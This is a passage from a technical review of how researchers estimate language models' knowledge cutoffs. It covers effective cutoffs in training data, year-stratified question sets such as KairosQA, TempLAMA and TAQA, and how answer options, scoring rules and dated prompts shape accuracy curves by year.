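| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 months |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | About 3 years |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 3 years |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 4 years |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 4 years 7 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 5 years 3 months |

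OLMo 2's training data ends later than the first OLMo's, but its effective cutoff is about a year and a half earlier. WikiSpan, as originally built, ends in April 2023, which could account for up to eight months of the gap in the last two rows, but not the rest.

Van Adrichem's team treats the gap as an error because they wanted to estimate when training data ends, and a test based on verb tense came much closer to that date. But a date in 2018 may accurately identify the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best.

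A model with an early effective cutoff can still know more recent facts. Suppose its training data contains twenty copies of the 2019 version of an article about the Hornets and one copy of the late 2024 version. The model may predict the older wording better throughout, even if it has learned from news reports that Lee is the coach. Only a few words of the article name the coach, so they have little effect on the article's perplexity. Li and colleagues reduce this problem in their own Wikipedia test by measuring perplexity only on proper nouns.

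### Why the older versions win

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes. New crawls contain a lot of old text, so adding a 2023 snapshot also adds Wikipedia versions from as far back as 2016. Duplicates also give some of those versions extra weight. A developer may include the latest version of a Wikipedia article once, while the crawls supply several copies of an older version.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters can miss copies with small differences. FalconRW contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty in which the matching passage differed only in its reference numbers, with [147] in one and [148] in the other. C4's developers set out to keep only one copy of any repeated run of three sentences, but the corpus still contained two copies of the article on the actress Natalie Portman that differed only in spaces and line breaks. RedPajama's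 Common Crawl text contained ten identical copies of one version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler.

Pythia provides the best evidence that repetition affects the effective cutoff. It includes one set of models trained on the ordinary Pile and another trained on a deduplicated version. Deduplication removed the deliberate repetition of the March 2020 Wikipedia but left older copies from Common Crawl. The standard models had a sharp minimum at March 2020, while those trained on the deduplicated version had no such minimum and an earlier effective cutoff.

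Removing duplicates made the models match older text, because the filter removed the copies that pulled the models toward March 2020 but missed many that pulled them toward earlier dates. This comparison is more informative than the one between RedPajama and the Pile models, which differ in many other ways. In a later table, however, van Adrichem and colleagues list March 2020 for the deduplicated Pythia models and cite *Dated Data*, so they may have repeated the result for the standard models.

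Researchers could trace these causes only because the models' developers had published the training data. Marone, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also tested closed models but could not verify those results as they could for OLMo, which Ai2 develops.

### Evidence from newer corpora

OLMo 2's training data is also public, and van Adrichem and colleagues counted the years that appear in it after the word "In", as in "In 2015". The most frequent year was 2008 in the large general corpus for the first stage of training and 2010 in the smaller, more carefully selected corpus for the second, even though the data extends to December 2023. These counts don't show that most of the text dates from 2008, because people often write about the past.

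They also counted phrases such as "In 2015 there was" and "In 2015 there is" to find the first year for which present and future verbs outnumbered past ones. That year was 2020 in the first-stage data and 2024 in the second-stage data. Counting years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence gave 2017 and 2023. Verb tense depends on when someone wrote the sentence, so these counts are a better guide to the text's age than mentions of years alone. They suggest that the general corpus is weighted toward text from several years before its end date.

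Even so, slices from different crawl years are not interchangeable. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained small models on Common Crawl text from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and found that the later the text, the worse the model did on news from 2011.

A much larger comparison comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They used three corpora based on Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. For each corpus, they trained a separate model of 411 million weights on every year and tested it on text from all the others. Let L(s, t) be the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, when a model trained on year s predicts text from year t. The cost of using the wrong year is then

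ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting the loss of the model trained on year t corrects for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. In all three corpora, ΔL was smallest for neighbouring years and grew as the years moved apart. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year predicted text from a later one than the other way round. Old text in new crawls would help produce this asymmetry, since a 2022 slice can contain pages from 2014 but not vice versa.

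Some of the difference between slices comes from changes in how the web was crawled rather than changes in the world. The sharpest change in the mix of subjects came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. Common Crawl widened its coverage that year to include more pages close to popular sites. A model trained on the 2016 slice may therefore do badly on the 2017 slice partly because it has seen fewer of those websites.

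Thomas and colleagues also ran a detector for AI-generated text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. Its estimates of the amount of such text were flat until the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022 and then rose sharply. As a result, even an accurate date of writing may not show how current a page's information is. A page that a language model wrote in 2024 may repeat what was true when that model's training data ended, such as the name of a coach who has since left.

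### What a 2024 slice can show about 2024

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models, each trained on a single crawl year from 2017 to 2024, in *What Improves During Pretraining?*. They note that a crawl year records when a crawler collected a page, not when the facts on it originated. A slice's 2024 label is therefore good evidence about the latest facts a model could have learned, but weak evidence about which facts it learned most thoroughly.

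Suppose a researcher trains a model on slices in date order and saves one checkpoint before the 2024 slice and one after it. The Hornets appointed Lee in May 2024, so the earlier checkpoint's training data cannot mention the appointment. If only the later checkpoint outputs his name as coach, the 2024 slice very probably supplied the fact. Finer slices would allow a closer test, since pages from the January to April crawls also predate the appointment.

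A correct answer about 2020 is harder to interpret. The later checkpoint may have learned from the 2020 slice that James Borrego was the coach, or it may have learned this from a 2020 article that a crawler fetched in 2024 or a history of the team written in 2024. A model trained on the 2024 slice alone could also answer the question, so a correct answer does not show that the later checkpoint retained anything from earlier training.

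If the later checkpoint still answers "Clifford" for late 2024, the researcher cannot tell why from the slice's label. Pages from the first months of the year correctly name Clifford, and older pages in the same slice may name him or Borrego. Many reports about Lee will appear only in later crawls, because people keep writing about an event after it happens. The researcher would need to search the slice and count the pages that name each man as coach to find out what the model could have learned from.

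## Building a question set stratified by year

A crawl date limits what a model could have read, but finding out what it learned requires a question set stratified by year, with a known answer to each question for its year. Plotting the model's score against the year in the question gives a year curve, whose shape depends on the questions as well as the model.

Fabre and colleagues built a question set stratified by year, KairosQA, to compare chronological and shuffled training. It covers 2014 to 2025.

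### From 17 million facts to 7,167 questions

Wikidata stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Charlotte Hornets, head coach, Charles Lee". Fabre's team kept relations that tend to change, including a player's team, a team's head coach and a person's employer. They reversed some of these relations. For example, Wikidata lists an award under the person who won it, but KairosQA asks who won the award in a given year.

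| Filter | What remained |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 17 million triplets |
| Remove triplets with a missing start date or an unreadable date | 5.4 million subjects |
| Remove subjects with nothing but a population figure | 4.9 million subjects |
| Remove subjects with no popularity measure | 1.9 million subjects |
| Keep answers that change at least twice between 2018 and 2025 | 35,246 subjects |
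| Keep the most popular 20% of subjects | 7,050 subjects, or about 7,400 subject–relation pairs |
| Remove the remaining population questions | 7,268 pairs |
| Repair or remove faulty questions | 7,167 pairs |

Each pair of a subject and a relation, such as the Hornets and their head coach, becomes one question that a researcher can ask about any year with a recorded answer. The question set excludes population figures because a correct reply would have to match an exact number.

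The popularity measure uses Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a subject appears in training text. The median subject's popularity was 1,378 in Wikidata and 78,194 in KairosQA. Fabre and colleagues wanted a model's low score to reflect confusion about dates more than lack of knowledge. But the proxy gives each subject a single figure for all years. A footballer who became famous in 2024 can pass the filter, and KairosQA may then include a question about which club he played for in 2014, when few people were writing about him.

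### The Hornets question, step by step

If Wikidata's dates match the news reports, James Borrego is the only Hornets coach on record for 2019 to 2021, Steve Clifford for 2023 and Charles Lee for 2025. There are two coaches on record for each of 2018, 2022 and 2024. The coach changed three times between 2018 and 2025, so the pair passes the change filter.

Early attempts to generate questions automatically often produced imprecise wording, so the researchers wrote a template by hand for each relation, such as "Who was the head coach of <subject> in {year}?" for coaches. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then reworded the template for each subject but kept the {year} placeholder. Replacing the placeholder with 2024 gives a question about that year.

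The wrong options come first from neighbouring years. For 2024, the answer for 2023 supplies Clifford and the answer for 2021 supplies Borrego. The year 2025 supplies nobody new, because Lee still had the job. When a subject's history runs out of names, GPT-4o mini suggests plausible fillers, and a program discards any that are too similar to a correct answer or to one another. The fillers in the paper's illustration are Mike D'Antoni and Kenny Atkinson. A finished item for "Who was the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in 2024?" could then have these four options:

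| Option | Origin |
|---|---|
| Charles Lee | Correct answer for 2024 |
| Steve Clifford | Answer for 2023 |
| James Borrego | Answer for 2021 |
| Mike D'Antoni | Filler from GPT-4o mini |

This version treats Lee as the only correct answer. If the record also lists Clifford for 2024, the scoring rules no longer allow him as a wrong option, and the program picks one of the two men at random as the correct answer. Atkinson could take Clifford's place among the wrong options. When the program picks Lee, the item becomes easier for a stale model, because Clifford, the answer it would probably have chosen, is no longer an option. The same happens with a footballer who changes clubs in the summer, since both clubs are valid for that year.

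### Repairing the awards

Awards caused the most serious problems. For a prize such as Album of the Year, Wikidata sometimes lists the singer as the winner and sometimes the album. This matters little in a multiple-choice test, but a model that writes its own answer could name the album when the answer key has the singer. The team used Anthropic's Claude to find such awards and split each into two questions, one about the person and one about the work. When a split left some years without an answer, Claude extracted the missing winners from the award's Wikipedia page. A person reviewed any answer that differed from the original record.

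Other awards were too broad. "Who received the Grammy Award in {year}?" has dozens of correct answers, so Claude identified the most prominent categories and the team collected the winners of each. They removed awards that go to several people at once with no way to distinguish them, because Wikidata may list only some of the recipients. Claude also flagged errors in other relations, such as a coach listed for the wrong team at a club with both men's and women's teams, a runner-up listed as the winner, and two athletes with the same name merged into one.

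Splitting an award counts one ceremony twice, which gives awards more weight. The repairs could also work less well for recent years. If Claude relied partly on its own memory to spot implausible answers, it would probably miss more errors about events near or after the end of its training. Extra errors in the newest years look like staleness, whereas a constant error rate across years lowers the whole year curve. Fabre and colleagues describe manual checks but give no error rate by year.

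### Other sources of questions

#### TempLAMA

Dhingra and colleagues also started from Wikidata when they built TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for _X_." In a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, they found 482,000 facts that began or ended after 2010 and linked two subjects with Wikipedia pages. From these they chose the nine relations with the most subjects whose answers had changed, and kept the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each relation. They wrote a separate query for each year from 2010 to 2020, for a total of 50,310.

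The limit of 1,000 subjects keeps any one relation from dominating. Employers and sports teams each supply about 18% of the queries, and political parties and offices about 15% each. TempLAMA is therefore a better sample of public careers than KairosQA. But it ends in 2020, and its early years are less reliable. When a fact had no start date, Dhingra's team assumed it was already true in 2010, so a chairperson who took over in 2016 could count as correct for 2011. KairosQA avoids this by discarding facts without a start date.

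Researchers still use TempLAMA, often after further filtering. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) keeps only subjects whose answer changes between years, and only years with a single correct answer. For the Hornets, the second rule would remove 2018, 2022 and 2024.

#### TAQA

Zhao and colleagues built TAQA from tables in the English Wikipedia of 1 January 2024. They considered Wikipedia's topics less skewed than Wikidata's, and most models train on its text. The steps were:

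1. Keep tables with a column of dates and an entry for every year from 2010 to 2023. This left 17,932 tables.
2. Show GPT-4 the page title and the table's rows for 2010, 2020 and 2023, and have it write questions about the other columns. This produced 96,309 questions.
3. Read each year's answer from the table, and keep questions with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023.
4. Remove near-duplicates, and keep only a tenth of the questions whose answers are numbers or occur more than 300 times.

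The result was 20,148 undated questions, of which 9,000 form the test set. In a manual check of 200 questions, 185 (92.5%) were correct. Six of the 15 incorrect questions came from tables with no real information about time. In another five, GPT-4 had added a condition that limited the question to one answer. Given the sample size, the true share of correct questions is probably between 88% and 96%.

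TAQA samples long, regular histories well. Because each table has an entry for every year from 2010 to 2023, much the same questions are available throughout that period. TAQA leaves out facts that nobody records in a table, facts that change only once or twice, and anything after 2023.

#### FreshQA

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions written by researchers and paid freelancers and meant to resemble what someone might type into a search engine. The test set has 125 questions of each of four types: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with a false premise. Each question has a date for its next review, and the team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

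FreshQA includes stable facts and a wide range of topics, so it shows whether a model does worse on changing facts than on stable ones. It is much less useful for plotting accuracy by year, because each version gives only the current answer and 125 questions leave a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points. Updates also change the test, since questions can move between categories. A question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise in 2023 but would become fast-changing if he remarried.

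An old answer can also become correct again. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was the latest winner again when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the right answer from old knowledge.

#### News and page updates

News is a steady source of questions about recent events. Dhingra's team built a second set, CustomNews, by sampling a million articles from each year between 2010 and 2020 and hiding names and dates in their sentences. In one sentence from 2020, the hidden name is Frank Lampard, who had criticised Liverpool after a match against his Chelsea side. Many of the facts are too minor or short-lived for Wikidata.

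As with web pages, the date of an article is only a rough guide to the date of its facts, and 2.1% of CustomNews sentences mention the year of publication. The questions also differ completely from one year to the next, so a lower score for one year may only mean that its questions were harder.

RealtimeQA, another set built from news, has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the others:

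| Question set | Questions | Average years tracked per question | Average number of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA | 5,798 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| TAQA | 20,148 | 21.5 | 15.6 |
| RealtimeQA | 5,152 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figure for TempLAMA is lower than 50,310 because it evidently counts each subject and relation once, whatever the number of years.

*DynaQuest* generates its questions from changes between versions of Wikipedia infoboxes, the summary panels beside articles. This method finds new answers soon after an editor enters them but misses changes no editor has recorded.

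### A different mix of questions each year

Even a carefully filtered set does not contain the same questions for every year. KairosQA has 4,718 valid items for 2014, rising to 6,762 for both 2021 and 2022 and falling to 6,073 for 2025. At least 2,044 of the questions for 2021 therefore have no answer for 2014. Some of their subjects were probably too young to have a professional career by then, while others have gaps in their Wikidata record. The types of question also change:

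| | 2014 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid items | 4,718 | 6,365 | 6,762 | 6,073 |
| Member of sports team | 38.3% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| Award received | 26.7% | 21.5% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| Position held | 15.1% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Head coach | 7.0% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| All others | 12.9% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |

Although the share of award questions falls by six points, their number hardly changes, from about 1,260 in 2014 to 1,245 in 2025. The number of questions about head coaches almost triples, from about 330 to 930. The share of coach questions rises most in 2018, the first year the filter checks for changes. Wikidata may have less complete records of who coached these teams before then, which could explain the increase.

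Suppose a model gets 50% of award questions right in every year, 20% of coach questions and 35% of everything else. Its overall score would still fall from 38.0% for 2014 to 35.8% for 2025, because the mix of questions changes. Between 2020 and 2024, only about 4% of the mix moves from one relation to another, so this shift cannot explain a large decline over those years.

The effect can be larger in question sets without matched subjects. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French trivia and found lower scores for questions about recent decades than for historical ones. The recent questions included more popular culture and news, which were among the models' weakest subjects overall.

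One remedy is to reweight the results by relation. If a(r, y) is the model's accuracy on relation r in year y, and w(r) is a fixed weight for that relation, the adjusted score is

S(y) = Σ w(r) × a(r, y)

where the sum runs over all relations and the weights add up to 1. With the 2021 shares as weights, the imaginary model scores 35.9% in every year. The drawback is that rare relations have few questions. Sports leagues make up 0.6% of the items for 2014, or about 28 questions, so giving them a large weight would make the result very noisy.

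Reweighting can also reduce the dominance of sport. Players' teams, head coaches and leagues together supply 46% of the questions for 2014 and 55% for 2025, before counting sporting awards. The unadjusted year curve therefore largely measures a model's knowledge of sport, which may be a poor guide to its knowledge of company directors or changes in the law. Weighting each major relation equally would help, as would plotting a separate curve for each, but neither can make up for subjects that the set doesn't cover.

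Another remedy is a fixed panel, which keeps only the pairs that have a valid answer in every year of the comparison. The same subjects then appear throughout, so subjects that enter in later years cannot change the average. A panel could have at most 4,718 pairs for 2014 to 2025 and 6,315 for 2020 to 2024.

A panel works best for offices and annual prizes. With athletes, it selects players with long careers, and one who was a star in 2015 may be at a small club by 2025. The question about 2025 is then harder, even though it names the same player. A panel also leaves out people who only recently became prominent, although users may be especially likely to ask about them.

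### The facts that change often enough

Requiring two changes in eight years removes more than 98% of the subjects that reach that stage. It also changes the mix of relations in KairosQA. Before this filter, the most common relations were where a person studied (30.1%) and worked (26.4%). In the finished set, employers account for about 1% of questions, and education is too rare to appear among the main relations. Sports teams rise from 11.7% to about 40%. The popularity filter probably contributed to these shifts, but the change requirement helps explain the loss of education questions, since most people do not change university twice in eight years.

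The filter favours footballers who move often, clubs that dismiss their coaches and prizes with a new winner every year. It excludes a company that replaced its head once, in 2021, even though people often ask who runs a company, and a model that still names the old head is out of date. Answers change even more often in TAQA, whose averages imply a different answer about every 17 months, compared with about every two years and eight months in TempLAMA. People have less time to write about each short-lived answer, so scores on these sets may make a model look more out of date than it would on ordinary questions.

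The filter counts changes only from 2018 to 2025, which can also distort the curve. An answer for 2015 may have been valid for a decade, since the filter requires no changes before 2018, while answers for later years come from a period in which every pair changed at least twice. The earlier questions may therefore be easier on average. To check, a researcher could compare how long the answers for each year remained valid, and match the years on that duration.

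Adding facts that changed once or not at all would give a broader sample and a point of comparison. *ViAdminShift* (2026) does this for Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. It stores the old answers alongside the new ones and includes administrative units that stayed the same. If a model does badly even on the unchanged units, its errors on the others may have little to do with the reform.

### Wrong options near the end of the record

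A question about 2023 can have wrong options from both before and after that year, such as Borrego and Lee for the Hornets' head coach. The same question about 2025 can only have earlier names, Clifford and Borrego, because the record ends that year. Questions about 2024 can take later options only from 2025, and many of their answers did not change that year.

This can make a model look fresher or staler than it is. A model that ignores the year in the question and always gives the latest coach it has learned would answer Lee every time, which is wrong for 2023 and right for 2025. If the rest of the set worked the same way, its year curve would rise steeply at the end even though it had not learned which coach belonged to which year. A model that always gives an older name would get the 2025 questions wrong, and its curve would fall.

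Symmetric options reduce the problem. Each question offers one earlier answer, one later answer and perhaps a filler besides the correct one, so always picking the latest name no longer works. However, a symmetric test for 2025 has to wait for answers from 2026 or later. Subjects whose answer has not changed since the year being tested must also be postponed or dropped.

Alternatively, a researcher can use only earlier answers as wrong options in every year. This makes the years more comparable and allows the newest year to be tested. However, a model that always picks the most recent name among the options would then score well in every year, so high accuracy would be weak evidence that a model can match facts to dates.

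Even symmetric options are not equally difficult for every model. A model whose training data end in 2023 can easily reject Lee, because nothing in those data says he coaches the Hornets. For a model trained on data to 2025, he is a plausible alternative to Clifford. Recording which wrong option a model chooses therefore helps. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10,063 questions about the years 2013 to 2024. It labelled each wrong option as past, future or irrelevant, and added irrelevant ones only when a subject's history had too few other names. These labels distinguish a preference for past answers from a preference for future ones.

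Filler answers also need care, particularly if some years have more of them than others. *MemToC* (2026), which tests how models handle false information from software tools, has a method that would transfer well. For questions about people, it uses the names of real people who have the same occupation, gender and citizenship as the correct person and were born in a similar period. It excludes anyone with articles in more than 40 language editions of Wikipedia, since a model might reject a very famous name without knowing the right answer.

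The strength of a wrong option also depends on the scoring method. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, compared ranking by probability with free writing. Wrong answers that people had written or taken from other historical sources were hard to beat in the ranking, but not especially strong against answers the models wrote themselves. If the type of wrong option changes from year to year, it could therefore change the shape of the cloze curve without affecting the curve for written answers.

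Fabre and colleagues tested their answer options by adding more to the 2024 questions. Their final chronologically trained model was right about 58% of the time with two options and 22% with twelve, close to what a model would score if it knew 15% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. Few coaches or players have twelve names in their history, so many of the extra options must have been fillers, and these seem to have been about as hard to reject as the real former answers. The team reports similar trends for other years. But the test varies only the number of options, so it does not show whether a question with three earlier names is as hard as one with a mix of earlier and later names.

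## How prompts and scoring rules shape the year curve

Either of two experiments can produce a year curve. In the first, a researcher asks an undated question once ("Who is the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets?") and scores the reply against the correct answer for each year. The curve peaks at the model's default year, the year whose answers it tends to give when the question doesn't specify a year. In the second, the researcher asks a separate dated question for every year and scores each reply only against that year's answer. This curve shows how well the model recalls the correct answer for the year in the question.

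Zhao and colleagues used the undated protocol for TAQA, and Fabre and colleagues used the dated one for KairosQA. The two charts look alike, but a fall after 2019 on the dated test means the model fails to give the later answers even when the question includes the year, while on the undated test the model may have learned those answers and still give the earlier ones.

### Year asked against year answered

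A table comparing the year each question asks about with the year the model's answer matches shows whether the model always gives its newest answer. Suppose 100 teams each had a different coach in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each year asked about, the table counts how many of the model's replies name the coach from each of the three years.

| Model | Year asked | 2022 coach | 2023 coach | 2024 coach | Never the coach |
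|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives its newest answer | 2022 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| | 2023 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| | No year | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Mostly follows the year | 2022 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| | 2023 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| | 2024 | 5 | 5 | 70 | 20 |
| | No year | 45 | 25 | 10 | 20 |

The dated score for a year is the cell where the year in the question matches the year of the answer. On 2024 questions alone, the always-newest model scores 80 and the second model scores 70, but the always-newest model's other rows show that it gives the same replies whatever year the question names. The undated curve is the "no year" row. In that row, the second model peaks at 2022 and looks stale, although it names 70 of the 2024 coaches when the question asks for them.

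A dated curve covering all three years would show that the always-newest model does badly on 2022 and 2023, but not why. A model that had lost the earlier names and made up others would have the same curve. In the table, this second model's wrong replies would fall in the last column instead of under 2024.

An answer often stays correct for more than a year. James Borrego coached the Hornets throughout 2019, 2020 and 2021, so the reply "Borrego" would count as correct for all three years. A researcher can avoid this by keeping only subjects whose answer is different in every year in the table.

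In real models, the default can lag far behind the end of the training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events and titles, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, wording each question in three ways. The base models gave the answer current at the end of their training data only 4% of the time. Another 81% of their answers had been correct at an earlier date, and 15% had never been correct. The instruction-tuned versions refused 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%, just over half of those they answered.

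### Ranking, lettered choices and free answers

In cloze scoring, dividing each candidate's log-probability by its length in characters can change which one ranks first. A 10-character name with a probability of 0.10 scores about −0.23 per character, and a 20-character name with a probability of 0.05 scores about −0.15. The longer name therefore ranks first after the division, although its raw probability is half as large. Fabre and colleagues divided by characters because it worked best in their tests.

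Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Carpe Diem*, ranked answers without any such correction. They took a small model trained on the February 2023 version of Wikipedia and trained it further on each month's changes from March to August. For facts that had changed, they compared the total log-probability of the outdated answer with that of the updated one. Outdated answers ranked higher in 17 of 18 results from the further-trained versions of the model, but never by more than 54% to 46%.

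The starting model also chose the outdated answer only 52–54% of the time, even though its Wikipedia training text predated the updates. If the test measured stored knowledge well, that figure should have been much higher. The small preferences after further training are therefore weak evidence that the models remained out of date.

In a lettered multiple-choice test, the prompt labels the candidates A to D, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters. This avoids the problem of name length, but the model must connect each letter with the name beside it. Small base models, and larger ones early in training, often cannot do this even when they have learned the answer.

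Fabre and colleagues saw this ability emerge on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions. Scores on the lettered version jumped after about 200 billion tokens in shuffled training and about 400 billion in chronological training. After the jump, the lettered format gave higher scores than cloze scoring. Their first chronological checkpoint was trained on only 315 billion tokens, so a lettered test would probably have put it at a disadvantage against a shuffled model trained on the same amount of text. Cloze scoring avoids that jump because the model only has to assign probabilities to names.

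Free generation, in which the model writes the answer itself, is closer to ordinary use, but it is harder and differences in wording can affect the score. On KairosQA, most models' year curves were flatter in free generation than in cloze scoring, though they still fell for recent years. One possible reason is that the cloze options come mainly from neighbouring years, which makes cloze scoring especially sensitive to confusion between those years. In free generation, a model can also fail because it cannot produce any of a subject's answers, which lowers its score in every year.

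The number of options affects cloze scores too. When Fabre and colleagues increased the options from two to twelve on KairosQA's 2024 questions, accuracy fell from about 58% to 22%. They compare the 22% with a random baseline of 7.7%, but that is the baseline for thirteen options, and for twelve it is 8.3%.

The model's lead over chance stays at roughly 15 points once there are more than eight options. The paper treats this as evidence of robust knowledge, but a model that knew only 15% of the answers and guessed the rest would level off in the same way. With n options, that model's lead would be 15 × (1 − 1/n) points, which is 7.5 for two options, about 13 for eight and about 14 for twelve.

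### Giving credit for older answers

An undated reply can be scored against one year or many. Zhao and colleagues defined three versions of F1 for this purpose. Let F(r, y) be the F1 score of reply r against the correct answer for year y, and let T be the target year:

- Target-year F1 = F(r, T)
- Maximum F1 over history = the highest F(r, y) for any year y from 2000 to 2023
- Decayed F1 = the highest value of F(r, y) × 0.8^|y − T| for any year y in the same period

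Target-year F1 gives no credit for a former answer, and maximum F1 gives full credit however old it is. Decayed F1 takes off a fifth for each year of distance from the target. For the Hornets with a target year of 2025, and with the record extended to that year, the scores are:

| Reply | Last year it was correct | Target-year F1 | Decayed F1 | Maximum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Lee | 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
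| Steve Clifford | 2024 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| James Borrego | 2022 | 0 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 1 |
| Kenny Atkinson | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borrego's name is three years out of date, so it gets about half credit. The formula also penalizes answers that are too new. If the target year were 2021, "Charles Lee" would also score 0.512, because he first became a correct answer in 2024.

Decayed F1 is hard to interpret on its own. An average of about 0.5 could come from a model whose answers are all three years old, or from one that is current on half the questions and completely wrong on the rest. Reporting all three scores distinguishes these cases, since the first model would have a maximum F1 of 1 and the second 0.5.

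Under maximum F1, a wrong name can also get partial credit if it happens to share a word with any correct answer. This may well happen on TAQA, where test questions have about 17 different answers on average.

### Llama 2 and its unused knowledge

Zhao and colleagues applied these scores to Llama 2 in 2024. They put five solved examples with unchanging answers, such as the capital of France, before each undated question. The 2019 peak described earlier comes from this test. The 62% gain from further training toward 2022 was a rise in target-year F1 from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100.

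| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | Target-year F1, 2022 | Decayed F1, 2022 | Maximum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated prompt | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Year added to the prompt | 24.4 | 37.9 | 52.8 |
| Year added, and examples with 2022 answers | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Further training toward 2022, undated prompt | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scoring rule. The same further training raised decayed F1 by 19% and slightly lowered maximum F1. Llama 2 was therefore no more likely to give an answer that had ever been true. It mainly replaced older true answers with newer ones.

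The prompting results are the best evidence that Llama 2 already held some of those newer answers. Adding "As of year 2022" to the prompt raised the 2022 score by 42%, even though it left the weights unchanged and supplied no facts about the subject of the question. Adding examples with 2022 answers as well brought the score almost to the level reached by further training.

Solved examples can steer a model toward a particular year even when the prompt doesn't state one. When Zhao and colleagues used time-sensitive examples with 2022 answers and no date, Llama 2 scored 27.6. In Fabre and colleagues' illustration, the example about the White House communications director names both the year 2024 and someone who held the job that year, so it may also help steer the model toward 2024. Comparisons between years are fairer if the examples are equally informative for each year.

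Zhao and colleagues also tested whether Llama 2 had merely learned the format of the questions. They trained it on another question set, Natural Questions, and separately on TAQA questions paired with answers from random years. Neither moved its answers toward 2022. Natural Questions moved them toward 2017, perhaps because many of that set's answers date from about then. The gain from training toward 2022 was also no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions, which suggests that Llama 2 had not mostly copied facts from them.

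Even after the further training, Llama 2's score for 2022 was only about half its maximum F1, so the evidence does not show that the model's knowledge of 2022 matched its knowledge of earlier years. Of the target years Zhao and colleagues tried, 2019 gave the best result, and 2010 and 2015 also gave better results than 2022. Facts about 2022 may have been missing from the weights, or present but harder to bring out. The training data also lacked the last months of that year.

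Some gains may not require stored knowledge. If an annual event had its 40th edition in 2021, a model can infer from the pattern that the 2022 edition was the 41st. Zhao and colleagues removed most numerical questions, so such inference probably explains little of the improvement. They could not check which facts were in Llama 2's training data, because that data is not public.

TAQA is less informative about small models. When Fabre and colleagues used its undated protocol on their own models and other open ones, F1 ranged from about 1.5% to 10%, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which exceeded 10% for 2019 only. Prompts that named a year improved the scores, but the differences between models were still too small to support firm conclusions, which was one of their reasons for building KairosQA.

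### When a date in the prompt helps

Adding a date to the prompt can make answers less accurate. Kim and colleagues put a phrase such as "As of May 2023," before questions about unchanged, new and edited facts, using the last month of each model's training data. The share of exactly correct answers fell markedly. When a question asked for a date, the models tended to repeat the one in the prompt.

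Their models had 737 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the largest Llama 2. Without the added date, the models answered only 2–3% of questions about updated facts exactly right, so a date had little recent knowledge to bring out. The researchers had also prepared the models for the test with 80,000 question-and-answer pairs about unchanged facts. Those questions probably had no date at the front, so the unfamiliar wording may itself have reduced accuracy. The result is a good reason to test a date prompt before relying on it, but it is not strong evidence that dates harm larger models.

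More recent papers test whether a prompt can make a model answer as though it were an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced three sets of questions for testing such prompts and found that the prompts only partly work. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on the same questions. A plain instruction to disregard everything after a given date worked on 65–81% of the factual questions. On questions where later events affected the answer only indirectly, it worked on 39–62% under the stricter of two scoring rules.

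Success rates generally rose when the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts from before it. GPT-4o's factual score rose from 65% to 74% and its indirect score from 51% to 66%, but gpt-oss-120b's factual score fell from 81% to 79%.

Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They told the model to adopt a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event's year and asked whether the event had ever occurred. With the plain instruction, it correctly answered "No" 72% of the time. Restating the cutoff and recalling facts raised this to 90%. Llama 3.3 could date every event, so missing knowledge did not cause the failures. But "No" was the right answer to every question with a cutoff, so part of the improvement could come from the model answering "No" more often in general. Including events from before the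 cutoff would test for this.

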